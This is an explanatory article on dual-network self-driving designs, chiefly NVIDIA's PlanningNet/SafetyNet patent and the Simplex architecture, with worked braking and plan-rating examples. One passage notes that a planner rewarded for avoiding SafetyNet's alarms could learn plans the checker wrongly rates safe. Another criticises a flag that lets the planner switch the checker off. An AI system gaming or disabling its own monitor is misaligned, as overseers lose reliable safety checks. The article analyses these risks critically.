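# Dual-network autonomous driving: a safety network that checks a planning network

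## The parts of a checked driving system

A checked driving system is a self-driving system in which one component plans the car's movements and another checks each plan before the car acts on it. In the dual-network version, both components are neural networks, which are programs trained on examples. The planning network turns sensor data into a path, and the safety network estimates whether that path is dangerous. NVIDIA proposed such a design in 2018, with networks named PlanningNet and SafetyNet. Other developers use the same structure but replace the safety network with another kind of checker.

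### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in the left lane of a one-way city street. It needs to turn right at the next junction, so it has to change lanes. A cyclist is riding in the right lane at 5 metres per second, 12 metres ahead of the car's front bumper.

The car's sensors capture the street many times a second. They include cameras, often with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. The planning network, or planner, combines the sensor data with the car's speed and route to produce a candidate path, a series of positions for the next few seconds. Some planners produce steering and pedal commands directly. Using a single learned model to turn sensor data into a path or commands is called end-to-end driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such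 systems still keep internal structure, such as a map of occupied space.

In this cycle the candidate path moves the car into the right lane over three seconds. The car gains 5 metres on the cyclist every second, so it reaches the bicycle's back wheel after 2.4 seconds, when most of the car is across the line.

The checker is any on-board component, learned or hand-written, that evaluates the planner's output before the car acts on it. A safety network is a checker that is itself a trained network. Some checkers return yes or no, while others give each of several candidate paths a hazard or safety score. The arbiter, a deliberately simple component, uses the plan and the checker's result to determine what reaches the actuators, which are the steering, throttle and brakes. If the checker classifies a planned lane change as unsafe, the arbiter overrides the plan by blocking or replacing the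 path.

After an override, the fallback takes control of the car. Here a mild fallback is enough, so the car stays in the left lane, slows down and lets the cyclist move ahead before trying again. In other situations the fallback may be a backup planner, a short corrective manoeuvre, a full stop or a human driver.

The checker can make two kinds of error. It misses a hazard if it fails to register the cyclist and lets the path through. It makes a false override if it blocks a harmless lane change when the cyclist is on a separate track behind a kerb. Neither figure means much alone, because a checker could avoid all missed hazards by blocking every path, or all false overrides by blocking none. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to publish a safety layer's trigger conditions, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort.

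### Why a learned planner has a checker at all

Many planners learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles theirs. Almost all of those recordings show good driving. Guan and colleagues describe how this lets errors compound. A small departure from what the human would have done puts the car in a situation that is rare in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger, and this continues until the car leaves its route or hits something. For example, few recordings begin with a car half a metre from a cyclist, so the network has had little chance to learn how to recover.

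Developers have partial remedies. ChauffeurNet, a planner that Guan and colleagues discuss, also trained on artificially disturbed driving, so its examples included recoveries. But rare events are too scattered for a planner to learn through ordinary imitation and too varied for any fixed set of tests to cover. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly for every permitted input, is much less developed than testing for large driving networks. Nobody can list in advance the scenes in which a given planner will fail.

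A further argument is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha illustrates this by imagining two sorting programs, a fast one too complex to verify and a slow one proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty.

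A driving plan has no such simple test of correctness. Sha argues that it is enough to show that a controller's command leads to a state still within a margin of stability, and to reject any command that might lead outside it, without proving the command correct. For the lane change, the checker has to establish only whether the car could still get out of trouble if it moved over now, not whether now is the best moment to do so.

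The comparison with sorting makes checking look somewhat easier than it is, though, because the list is complete and in memory, while the checker gets its information about the street through sensors. If it has not detected the cyclist, it will approve the path however well it reasons about paths.

### Run-time monitoring and railway interlocking

A run-time monitor is a component that watches a system while it operates and triggers a response when a safety condition is about to fail. Such monitors are common in safety-critical control, including aviation, where the approach is called run-time assurance. In *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) distinguish monitors that test against a precise written specification from those that have no specification and can only check whether incoming data resemble the training data. The second kind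 detects unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to danger. An unusual lorry may be harmless, while a cyclist beside a car is a common sight in cities but may be at risk.

Railways have had a checker with a written specification since the nineteenth century. To send a train through a junction, a signaller sets the points (the movable rails) and then clears a signal. A device called the interlocking sits between the signaller's controls and the track. It was originally a frame of sliding metal bars, later used electrical relays, and is now often a computer. It holds the signal at red unless the points along the route are set correctly and cannot move, and no conflicting route is open. It blocks dangerous combinations even when the signaller is tired or new to the job, but it does not decide which train should go first.

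The railway signaller corresponds to a car's planner, the interlocking to the checker and arbiter together, and the red signal to the fallback. Interlocking is workable because points have two positions and a route is either open or closed, so engineers can list every forbidden combination, and because a train standing at a red signal is normally safe. Neither condition holds on a street, where positions and speeds vary continuously and a car that stops abruptly in moving traffic risks being hit from behind.

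### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies the same principle to machines that move continuously. It began as a way to upgrade factory and defence software without stopping the plant. The usual protection is to run several copies of a program and take a majority vote, but *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a problem with upgrading such a system. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

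Simplex switches between two controllers instead of taking a vote. A high-performance controller that nobody has verified normally runs the machine, and a simpler one that engineers trust is the backup. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the trusted controller before the state becomes unrecoverable. In one demonstration, audience members rewrote the software that kept an inverted pendulum upright and could insert any bug they liked. According to the 1995 report, their changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

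Sha's favourite working example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

One argument for a simple standby, rather than a second controller as capable as the first, comes from a model in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same name. The model defines reliability as e^(−C/E), where C is the complexity of the software and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single version has a reliability of about 0.90. If three teams split the same effort, the reliability of each version drops to 0.74. A majority vote among the three gives 0.83, which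 is still worse than the single version, even on the generous assumption that their faults are independent. Sha chose the formula to fit some general postulates about software and did not measure it, so the figures are only illustrative. He concluded that a simple, reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity around it.

### The switching rule, worked for a braking car

The decision module must switch to the trusted controller before the car reaches the limit of safety, while that controller still has room to act. Foo's slides give the example of a car heading for a wall, where trying to stop just before impact would not prevent the collision.

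Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the rule precisely. Let s be the present state (for a car, its position and speed relative to everything nearby), a the proposed action, and f(s, a) the state one time step later. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the trusted controller is in charge. The rule is then:

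*Switch to the trusted controller if f(s, a) lies outside R.*

R depends on the trusted controller and the physics. The high-performance controller affects the check only through the action it proposes, so it can be a neural network.

Phan and colleagues illustrate the region with a rover whose trusted controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration b, the braking distance is v²/(2b). The state is recoverable if that distance is less than the gap to the obstacle. The same calculation works for a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

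A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a maximum deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared has a braking distance of 225/15 = 15 metres. In this example, the car makes a decision every tenth of a second and the gap is 16.7 metres.

- If the planner proposes to hold its speed, the car covers 1.5 metres before the next decision. The gap is then 15.2 metres, and the car still needs 15 metres to stop. The action is recoverable, and the planner stays in control.
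- If the planner proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 1.51 metres and reaches 15.2 metres per second. It now needs 15.4 metres to stop and has 15.19. The action is unrecoverable, and the trusted controller brakes at once.

The calculation is exact, but it depends on the assumed deceleration. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 28 metres to stop. A decision module that assumed a dry road would start braking with about 15 metres left, and the car would hit the stopped vehicle at roughly 10 metres per second. A real system would also have to allow for the delay before the brakes take effect.

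For more complicated machines, finding R takes most of the work. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) obtains R by formally verifying the trusted controller. Other methods compute every state the machine could reach at run time and check for overlap with obstacles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing R as the main constraint on safe switching.

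The trusted controller also has to hand control back eventually. According to Phan and colleagues, in traditional Simplex it never does, which would leave a car parked behind the obstacle. Their version returns control when a simulation of the next few steps shows no new switch, or when the state is far enough from the boundary to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In a simulation in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a car is heading for a stopping place on the shoulder when another vehicle brakes. A collision-avoidance controller takes over and brakes too, then returns control once the other vehicle has finished braking, and the car reaches the shoulder.

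Only part of the Simplex design carries over to city driving. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-authored, acknowledges that nobody had built a trusted controller that could do everything a self-driving car must do without more or less duplicating the existing software. The paper's safety layer instead only has to bring the car to a safe state, and it guards against specific faults, beginning with obstacles that the main system fails to detect.

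### When the monitor is itself a trained network

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) states that the traditional guarantee requires engineers to verify both the decision module and the safety controller. Using a safety network means giving up verification of the decision module. Instead of relying on a region R that someone derived from braking distances and stated assumptions, the network computes a score from the scene and the plan, and the arbiter overrides the plan when the score exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples determines where the boundary of safety falls. Raising the threshold reduces false overrides but increases missed hazards.

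A learned safety network can cover situations that no formula describes, such as a cyclist who glances over one shoulder and starts to drift, because examples of them can go into its training set. Cheng and colleagues note that a specification for camera-based perception is very hard to write from first principles, so engineers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification. The drawback is that an error in the boundary can't be traced to one place. An engineer can find and correct a wrong deceleration figure in a braking rule, but a safety network that misjudges cyclists at dusk has no such line to correct, and its makers may learn of the error only when a car encounters that situation on the road. The safety network also shares the planner's weakness in rare scenes unless it is trained on different examples.

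An experiment by Phan and colleagues, who trained controllers to balance an inverted pendulum, suggests how much the choice of training examples matters. Whenever one group of learners proposed an unrecoverable action, a trusted controller substituted a safe one, and the learners trained on the substitute. Another group trained on their own bad actions, with a penalty attached. The researchers then started the finished controllers from 1,000 random positions. Those that had learned only from corrected actions produced an unrecoverable action in every trial, while those that had learned from penalised mistakes produced none. These were controllers, not checkers, and balancing a pendulum is very different from driving, but the result gives some reason to think that a network trained only on safe behaviour does not learn the limits of safe behaviour.

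Developers and researchers give four answers to the question of what should check the planner:

- A network trained on unsafe driving should do it, because it has learned from examples what a dangerous plan looks like.
- A second driver should do it, by planning the same stretch of road independently and treating a large disagreement as a warning.
- Explicit rules should do it, with distances, speeds and priorities that engineers have written down and can inspect.
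- Nothing separate should do it, because one network can produce several plans, rate them and choose the best.

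## NVIDIA's PlanningNet and SafetyNet design

*Detection of hazardous driving using machine learning* (Shirvani, Bramley and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by NVIDIA, proposes running two neural networks side by side in a car. PlanningNet learns how to drive, while SafetyNet, which checks it, learns from unsafe driving what to avoid. A provisional application in January 2018 secured an early date for the idea, and the full application followed a year later. The US patent office granted it in October 2021 as patent 11,150,663.

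The patent's main claim is broad. It protects a pair of networks running in parallel, where one plans how to avoid obstacles and the other identifies unsafe driving, checks the plan and can cause the system to override or modify it. The hazard score, the arbiter and the intention signal appear only in narrower claims, and the description presents most other details as options, so SafetyNet is a family of related designs rather than one finished product.

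### What each network does

PlanningNet detects objects, plans a path around them and issues commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. It already has to avoid accidents, and SafetyNet approaches that same goal differently. Shirvani and colleagues compare SafetyNet to a passenger who does not know how to reach the destination but can judge how dangerous the driver's next move is. They also see this division of labour as a way to split the safety goal into more manageable parts under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles.

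NVIDIA cites a precedent from aviation, an Airbus system that was on about 430 airliners when the *Wall Street Journal* described it in 2016. The system can't land an aircraft, but it assesses the approach to the runway eight times a second and warns the pilots if they probably won't be able to stop in time. On the ground, it applies maximum braking if necessary.

The inventors also compare the design to railway interlocking, though they accept that roads are probably too varied for its exhaustive rules. Both precedents support the idea that a checker does not need driving skill. But because they rely on explicit calculations or rules, they are not evidence that a network can learn the checking task from examples.

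SafetyNet works from a summary of the scene. Its inputs include:

- the position, path and speed of each detected object;
- the weather, road conditions and visibility;
- an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and marks those that contain something;
- the path that PlanningNet proposes, or several paths if it has them;
- the steering, throttle and brake commands about to take effect, with a few recent ones from memory;
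- the selected driving mode, such as comfort or sport.

Most of these are results from other software in the car, so engineers can generate training scenes in the same summary format without producing realistic images. But any object that the detection software misses will also be missing from the summary. Shirvani and colleagues suggest that the list of obstacles could come from a separate source, though they don't require it.

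The driving mode is a surprising input for a safety checker, but the inventors reason that hard acceleration or frequent sideways movement might be acceptable in a sporty mode and unacceptable in a normal one. They also say training could penalise undue discomfort, so the hazard level may reflect discomfort as well as danger.

SafetyNet's main output is a hazard level, which in one version is a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for each proposed plan. The inventors don't define it as a probability of collision or specify how it should combine a crash's likelihood and severity, so a likely scrape and an unlikely fatal crash might get the same score. A score of 0.5 could also mean different things in two separately trained networks, so engineers would need to recheck their thresholds whenever they retrained SafetyNet.

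### Choosing among rated plans

Shirvani and colleagues describe three ways SafetyNet can affect the car's movements. In one, the rating mode, PlanningNet always keeps at least two plans ready, ranked by priority. SafetyNet gives each plan a hazard level, and the arbiter selects the highest-priority plan among those with the lowest hazard level.

The plan with the highest priority may not be the least hazardous, so the arbiter needs two thresholds, which engineers would set through testing and rules of thumb. One is the alarm level, the hazard level at which the arbiter starts comparing plans. The other is the smallest difference in hazard that it takes into account.

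Consider again the car that needs to reach the right lane while a cyclist rides ahead in that lane. All the numbers in this example are invented. PlanningNet offers three plans, in this order:

- Plan A moves into the right lane at once, and has a hazard of 0.62.
- Plan B slows down, lets the cyclist move ahead and then changes lanes behind the bicycle. Its hazard is 0.18.
- Plan C stays in the left lane and misses the turn, with a hazard of 0.15.

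The alarm level is 0.5, and the arbiter treats hazards that differ by less than 0.05 as tied. Plan A has the highest priority, but its hazard is above the alarm level, so the arbiter compares all three plans. C has the lowest hazard. B's is only 0.03 higher, so B and C tie, while A's is 0.47 higher, which rules it out. The arbiter chooses B because PlanningNet gave it higher priority than C, so the car lets the cyclist go ahead and still makes its turn.

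If B had a hazard of 0.25, the difference from C would be 0.10, and the arbiter would choose C, sending the car on a detour. If instead A had a hazard of 0.45, it would be below the alarm level, and the arbiter would accept it without comparing it with B, even though B is less than half as hazardous. The alarm level determines how much risk the car accepts to keep its preferred plan.

The inventors do not specify whether the arbiter compares each plan's hazard with that of the next plan or with that of the safest plan. Suppose three plans, in priority order, have hazards of 0.23, 0.19 and 0.15, and the first triggers a comparison because it exceeds the alarm level of 0.2. If the arbiter compares each plan with the next, both differences are 0.04, which it ignores, so it keeps the first plan. If it compares each plan with the safest, it rejects the first plan, whose hazard is 0.08 higher,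 and chooses the second, whose hazard is only 0.04 higher.

Rating plans is also of limited help when every plan is dangerous. The arbiter can still identify the plan with the lowest hazard level, but Shirvani and colleagues accept that the hazard level may not be enough to decide on.

NVIDIA continued to work on path selection. *Efficient safety aware path selection and planning for autonomous machine applications* (Ng, Nister and colleagues, 2021) describes weighting a car's possible paths by obstacle avoidance or other safety considerations.

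### Replanning and short corrections

If PlanningNet has no acceptable alternative ready, SafetyNet can send it the alarm and make it plan again. The inventors suggest a limit of about 100 milliseconds from the alarm to the corrected action, or three camera frames at 33 milliseconds each. Until the new plan arrives, the arbiter leaves the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes unchanged. If PlanningNet takes too long, or its new plan also raises an alarm, the arbiter switches to a backup system or to manual control.

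The car in the example travels one metre in 100 milliseconds. Holding the commands steady does no harm if the car is still going straight along the left lane, but if the alarm comes halfway through the lane change, the wheels stay turned towards the cyclist for another metre. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the car would travel three metres in that time.

Replanning also depends on how PlanningNet can use an alarm. The inventors don't specify whether the alarm includes the hazard's location or type. If PlanningNet receives only a high hazard level, it has to find a better path without information about what was wrong with the old one. It would probably need training with such alarms to do this well.

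In the remaining mode, SafetyNet supplies the correction itself. It reacts within milliseconds and proposes changes to the steering, throttle or brakes for a limited time, such as one or two seconds. The arbiter uses SafetyNet's commands for that period, then returns control to PlanningNet or, if PlanningNet continues to produce unsafe plans, passes control to a backup planner or a human driver.

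At 10 metres per second, a correction of one or two seconds covers 10 to 20 metres of road. A network that controls a car over that distance needs some driving ability, even if it can't plan a route. This mode also differs from the Simplex architecture, where a simple controller that engineers trust takes over. Here one trained network both detects the danger and makes the correction, so if it mistakes a harmless shadow for an obstacle, it may swerve. The inventors still prefer a SafetyNet that can respond, because one that only blocks plans can leave the car stuck while PlanningNet keeps proposing plans that SafetyNet rejects.

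The arbiter should consist of the simplest hardware and software available at the highest safety level. It can also take account of a hand-written safety program, which SafetyNet could supplement or, in some applications, replace. In a larger version, the car has a main driving system and a complete backup, each with its own SafetyNet. SafetyNet has no driving plan, so it can't vote on where to go, but it can identify one system's output as dangerous. The arbiter can then use the other system's output, a choice it couldn't make just by comparing the two.

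### The intention signal

A car that starts moving left may be changing lanes to overtake, or it may be drifting because PlanningNet has failed. Shirvani and colleagues have PlanningNet send an intention signal to SafetyNet so that it can tell the two apart. If the signal indicates a move to the left lane to pass the vehicle in front, SafetyNet can treat the movement as deliberate. Without a signal, the same movement is a sign that something is wrong.

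In its simplest form, the signal is a yes-or-no flag that PlanningNet sets before a manoeuvre that would otherwise look abnormal. SafetyNet then suppresses some of its alarms. In one version the flag disables all of SafetyNet's outputs, and in another it makes SafetyNet apply a different safety standard.

A more detailed signal could distinguish a routine manoeuvre from an emergency. If PlanningNet has to swerve around an obstacle, SafetyNet could allow sharper steering than usual but still raise an alarm if the swerve seemed likely to cause an accident. SafetyNet could also check its own inputs for the obstacle, which the inventors suggest as a way to confirm that it is working properly. The same check could confirm that the emergency is real before SafetyNet relaxes its standard, which seems at least as useful.

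The version that disables SafetyNet entirely is hard to defend. A planner that has missed the cyclist would still correctly flag its lane change as intentional, which would switch off the component that might have stopped it. The flag can separate deliberate movements from erratic ones, but a deliberate movement can still be dangerous. Adjusting the standard is safer than suspending the check, because SafetyNet can then allow for an intended lane change and still assess whether there is room.

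### Other kinds of second network

SafetyNet is one of several second networks in the patent. They differ mainly in the kinds of fault they are meant to catch. A random hardware fault, such as a failed memory cell, affects one unit. A systematic fault is present in every unit of the same design. It may be a mistake in a chip's layout or a fault in the software, as when the training data lack a particular kind of scene.

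Running an exact copy of PlanningNet on a second processor is a good way to catch random hardware faults, because they make the two outputs differ. But it is almost useless for catching systematic faults, because both copies make the same mistake and their outputs still match.

SimpleNet is a less precise copy of PlanningNet. It receives some or all of PlanningNet's inputs and signals an error if PlanningNet's output differs from its own by more than a set amount. It would be too inaccurate to drive the car, but the inventors consider it accurate enough to catch major deviations. They suggest running the two networks on different kinds of processor, so that a flaw in one chip design doesn't affect both.

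CheckNet tests whether an output is plausible. If PlanningNet marks an area of road as free, CheckNet can check for radar detections inside it. Shirvani and colleagues compare this to checking the inverse of a large matrix, which is similar to Sha's sorting example. CheckNet can detect a conflict between the free area and the radar data, but not which network made the error.

LegalNet assesses whether a plan complies with local traffic law. The inventors think ordinary code would probably handle strict rules better, and that a network is more suitable for the customs around them, such as keeping up with traffic at 70 miles per hour in a 65 zone. They propose training it on police decisions and court rulings. In their example, it could indicate that driving 8 miles per hour over the limit rarely leads to a ticket in Los Angeles County but often does in Kern County. This information concerns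 enforcement and has little to do with whether the speed is safe.

MoralNet is for situations in which every action may cause harm, as when a child runs into the road and the car can only hit the child, an oncoming vehicle or a telephone pole. Its training data would consist of driving dilemmas with answers based on the ethics of Aristotle, Kant, Mill and Rawls. These philosophers disagree, and the inventors don't explain who would decide which answer is correct. The inventors would generally prefer to leave such choices to a human driver, but recognise that there may be no time to do so.

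The table compares the networks. The ratings for fault coverage come from Shirvani and colleagues.

| Second network | Task | Training data | Capacity | Random hardware faults | Systematic hardware faults | Systematic software faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Produce the same plan | Same as PlanningNet | Same as PlanningNet | High | Very low | Very low |
| SimpleNet | Detect large deviations | Same as PlanningNet, with a different error limit | Lower precision | High | Low | Low or very low |
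| CheckNet | Test plausibility | Separate, and easy to synthesise | Simpler | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| SafetyNet | Rate danger | Unsafe driving | Simpler in some versions | High | High | High |
| LegalNet | Assess legality | Police decisions and court rulings | Not specified | High | High | High |
| MoralNet | Choose between harms | Driving dilemmas | Not specified | High | High | High |

The inventors reason that a network with a different task and different training data is less likely to repeat PlanningNet's mistakes. That is plausible for systematic software faults, which are SafetyNet's main target. The high ratings for hardware faults are harder to accept. A failed memory cell might make the car brake gently for no reason or take the wrong exit, and neither is necessarily unsafe, illegal or immoral. SafetyNet, LegalNet and MoralNet could all approve the result, whereas comparing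 PlanningNet's output with that of an exact copy would reveal the fault. Shirvani and colleagues themselves describe SimpleNet's coverage of random hardware faults as more quantifiable, because SimpleNet performs the same task as the planner.

The inventors state that SafetyNet's coverage of software faults depends on its training, which they call the main area of complexity. Its "high" coverage rating therefore describes what a well-trained SafetyNet might achieve. They rate the difficulty of training as high for SafetyNet and MoralNet, medium for CheckNet and LegalNet, and low for SimpleNet, an exact copy that needs no extra training.

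A car could combine several of these networks, and engineers could merge the planner and a checker into one. The inventors expect the greatest diversity from separate networks that learn from different data and run on different hardware.

### In what sense the design is adversarial

The label "adversarial-style" fits this design only loosely. The main claim refers to SafetyNet's outputs as "oppositional" because SafetyNet checks for reasons a plan is dangerous, while PlanningNet looks for a good way to drive. But both networks are meant to get the car through traffic without an accident. SafetyNet gains nothing by making PlanningNet fail, and Shirvani and colleagues state that it doesn't work against the planner.

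The inventors use "adversarial" only for a network designed to trick or defeat another network or program. Their example is RecklessdriverNet, which learns to drive recklessly. It simulates a misbehaving PlanningNet and is one source of the unsafe examples from which SafetyNet learns to recognise reckless plans. The inventors also want the variety it provides to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network does well on scenes like those in its training data but badly on others. RecklessdriverNet is used only in training and never controls the real car.

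PlanningNet and SafetyNet can train separately, on different data, and both then run in the car. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, two networks train against each other. A generator produces imitations, such as fake photographs, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples. The generator improves by producing imitations that the discriminator classifies as real.

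One option in the patent, using SafetyNet's alarms to train PlanningNet, comes closer to that contest. If the training simply rewarded PlanningNet for avoiding alarms, it could learn to produce plans that SafetyNet wrongly rates as safe. A fall in the number of alarms would then not prove that the driving had improved, so engineers who used this option would need some other measure of safety, such as collisions in simulation.

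SafetyNet's opposing perspective offers no particular protection against attacks on sensors, such as putting stickers on a road sign so that a camera system misreads it, or sending false signals to a lidar unit. Researchers also call these attacks adversarial, but the adversary is a person outside the car. If SafetyNet gets its list of objects from the same software as PlanningNet, and an attack makes that list wrong, SafetyNet will assess the plan against the same false scene.

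### What the patent leaves untested

Shirvani and colleagues report no experiments with a trained SafetyNet, in simulation or on the road, and give no rates of missed hazards or false overrides. They calculate that two networks which each miss 0.1% of hazards might together miss only 0.0001%, but this is an illustration that assumes the misses don't overlap. Patent examiners consider whether an invention is new, not obvious and described well enough to build, so the grant is no evidence that SafetyNet would make a car safer. The patent also doesn't show that NVIDIA or anyone else has deployed the design.

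NVIDIA's later accounts describe a different kind of second system. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety as Mercedes-Benz* that the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end AI driver with a parallel "classical safety stack". "Classical" usually refers to software with separate, engineered stages, although some of those stages may use trained networks. In its launch announcement for the car, NVIDIA says the end-to-end system handles the core driving, while the classical one provides redundancy and guardrails. As in the patent, two systems work in parallel, but neither of these accounts mentions a network that has learned how not to drive.

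NVIDIA has also developed a checker, described in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, based on the principle that the car must start a safety procedure, or do something equivalent, before it is too late to avoid a collision. Alternative plans are still rated, but by the planner itself. NVIDIA's safety report describes a planning module that finds several trajectories and scores them.

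## The case for a checker trained on unsafe driving

A hand-written rule covers only the hazards that an engineer has thought of and described. An engineer can easily set a minimum distance to a cyclist, and a larger one for wet roads. It is much harder to write a rule for a cyclist who wobbles under a heavy bag while passing a parked van whose driver has just switched off the engine. Each detail makes a lane change riskier, and a city street produces more combinations of such details than anyone could list. The case for a learned checker is that a network can pick up these combinations from examples, as long as some of the examples show driving that goes wrong.

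The recordings that planners learn from contain very few examples of unsafe driving. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) attribute this to the skill of the recorded driver, who avoids the situations that lead to crashes. A checker trained on the same recordings would also lack these examples.

Zhang and Cho also argue that the checker has the easier task. The planner has to turn every camera image into a steering angle, while the checker only has to separate situations the planner can handle from those it can't. They suggest that it might simply learn to tell a crowded road from an empty one. That would be easy, but a checker that flagged every crowded road would override many harmless plans in a city.

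An experiment with a taxiing aircraft gives some evidence that training a checker on examples of failure helps. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a controller that steers along a runway using camera images. For six combinations of daylight and cloud, they calculated the starting positions from which it would run off the runway. They trained a classifier on images from those positions and used it to trigger a fallback controller. The classifier outperformed detectors that relied on the original controller's uncertainty or on errors in its position estimates, many of which are harmless. A runway is far simpler than a street, but the comparison is a fair test of whether a checker can learn something from failures that it couldn't get from uncertainty.

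### Where the unsafe examples come from

The cheapest way to label plans for training is with a program. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a checker this way. The program covers the car's outline with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or edge of the drivable area. There is no penalty if d is at least R. Otherwise, the penalty is e^(R−d) − 1 for an obstacle and R − d for an edge.

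If R is 1.2 metres and d is 0.7 metres, the penalty is 0.65 for an obstacle and 0.5 for a road edge. The program adds up the penalties for all the circles, averages them over the length of the plan and labels the plan unsafe if the result exceeds a threshold. A network trained on these labels may learn to anticipate a collision from the layout of the scene. But it can't learn about dangers that the program doesn't measure, such as the wobbling cyclist, who may still be at a normal distance.

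A reckless driver can supply unsafe examples of a different kind. NVIDIA's patent proposes a network for this role. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016) used a human instructor, who played a racing game and alternated between driving properly and driving along or over the edge of the road. Staged reckless driving is easy to produce in quantity, but it may not look like a planner's real mistakes, such as a smooth, ordinary lane change made after failing to detect a cyclist.

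Adversarial agents search for those mistakes directly. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) simulated two cars on a motorway. A network trained to keep a two-second gap drove the rear car, and the adversary drove the front one. The adversary's reward grew as the time gap shrank. They limited its speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible, since an earlier adversary without such limits had learned to ram its target from behind at high speed.

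They tested two following networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). In more than 8,000 simulated hours, the adversary caused 11,243 collisions, all but 16 of them with the imitation network. Ten hours of hand-designed tests had produced no collisions with either network and had made the imitation network look safer. The collisions revealed that whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, the imitation network accelerated to close it, even if the car in front was braking.

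Kuutti and colleagues wanted to test planners, but each of these collisions could also serve as a training example for a checker. Thousands of collisions may include only a few distinct kinds of crash, though, because the adversary tended to settle on a single way of causing crashes in any one training run. Different runs produced different tactics, which suggests training many adversaries briefly instead of one for a long time.

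Crash records document real failures and their consequences, but few exist for any particular hazard. A police report usually comes without a camera or lidar recording, so engineers have to reconstruct the scene in a simulator and guess the missing details. Most crashes also involve human drivers, whose typical mistakes, such as looking at a phone, differ from a planner's.

Human takeovers, also called disengagements, are more relevant because they involve the planner that the checker will supervise. When a test driver takes the wheel, engineers can label the preceding few seconds as unsafe and train a network to predict the takeover. However, this failure predictor learns the test driver's judgement. Drivers also take over because of a wrong turn, an uncomfortable bend or the end of a shift, and labelling those moments as unsafe would teach the network to raise false alarms. If the driver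 misses a danger and the car avoids it by luck, the recording is labelled safe.

Engineers can correct some of these labels by replaying the scene in a simulator, with the planner left in control, to see whether it would have crashed. Takeover data also go out of date, because a retrained planner fails in different places than its predecessor did.

### Two early safety networks

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a small network, the safety policy, to predict when a planner is about to depart from what an expert would do and needs a takeover. It builds on DAgger, a training method in which the learner drives and an expert labels every situation with the action the expert would have taken. This corrects the learner's mistakes but takes a lot of the expert's time. In SafeDAgger, the expert labels only the situations where the safety policy predicts a departure.

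Let a be the planner's steering angle and a* the expert's, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho define a situation as unsafe if

*(a − a\*)² > 0.0025,*

which means that the two angles differ by more than 0.05. By this standard, about 22% of the initial training examples were unsafe. The safety policy has to predict the label without access to a*. It reads the planner's internal features, taken from the last of the layers that process the camera image, and never receives the image itself.

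The experiments used TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a rule-based program given the exact positions of the other cars. A planner trained by plain imitation drove the test tracks perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert, which it did 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the planner drove perfectly on its own. Each round also retrained the safety policy, so it adapted to the planner's changing weaknesses.

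These results depend on a fallback driver with perfect information, which no real car has. The definition of "unsafe" is also narrow because it ignores braking. If the planner and the expert both steer straight towards a stopped car, but only the expert brakes, the situation counts as safe.

Hilleli and El-Yaniv used a safety network to protect a planner while the planner learned by trial and error. The network scored each pair of camera images from −1 for the riskiest situations to 1 for the safest. When the score fell below a threshold, the network switched control to a safer policy until the car was out of danger. That policy had learned to steer by imitating about two hours of human play. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h, so the planner controlled only the steering, and there were no other vehicles on the road.

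The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch, a block of 15,000 frames.

| Epochs | Random starting network | Network pre-trained by imitation | Pre-trained network with safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 116.6 | 67 | 47 |
| 3–12 | 104.7 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
| 12–39 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 36.1 |
| 39–120 | 41 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

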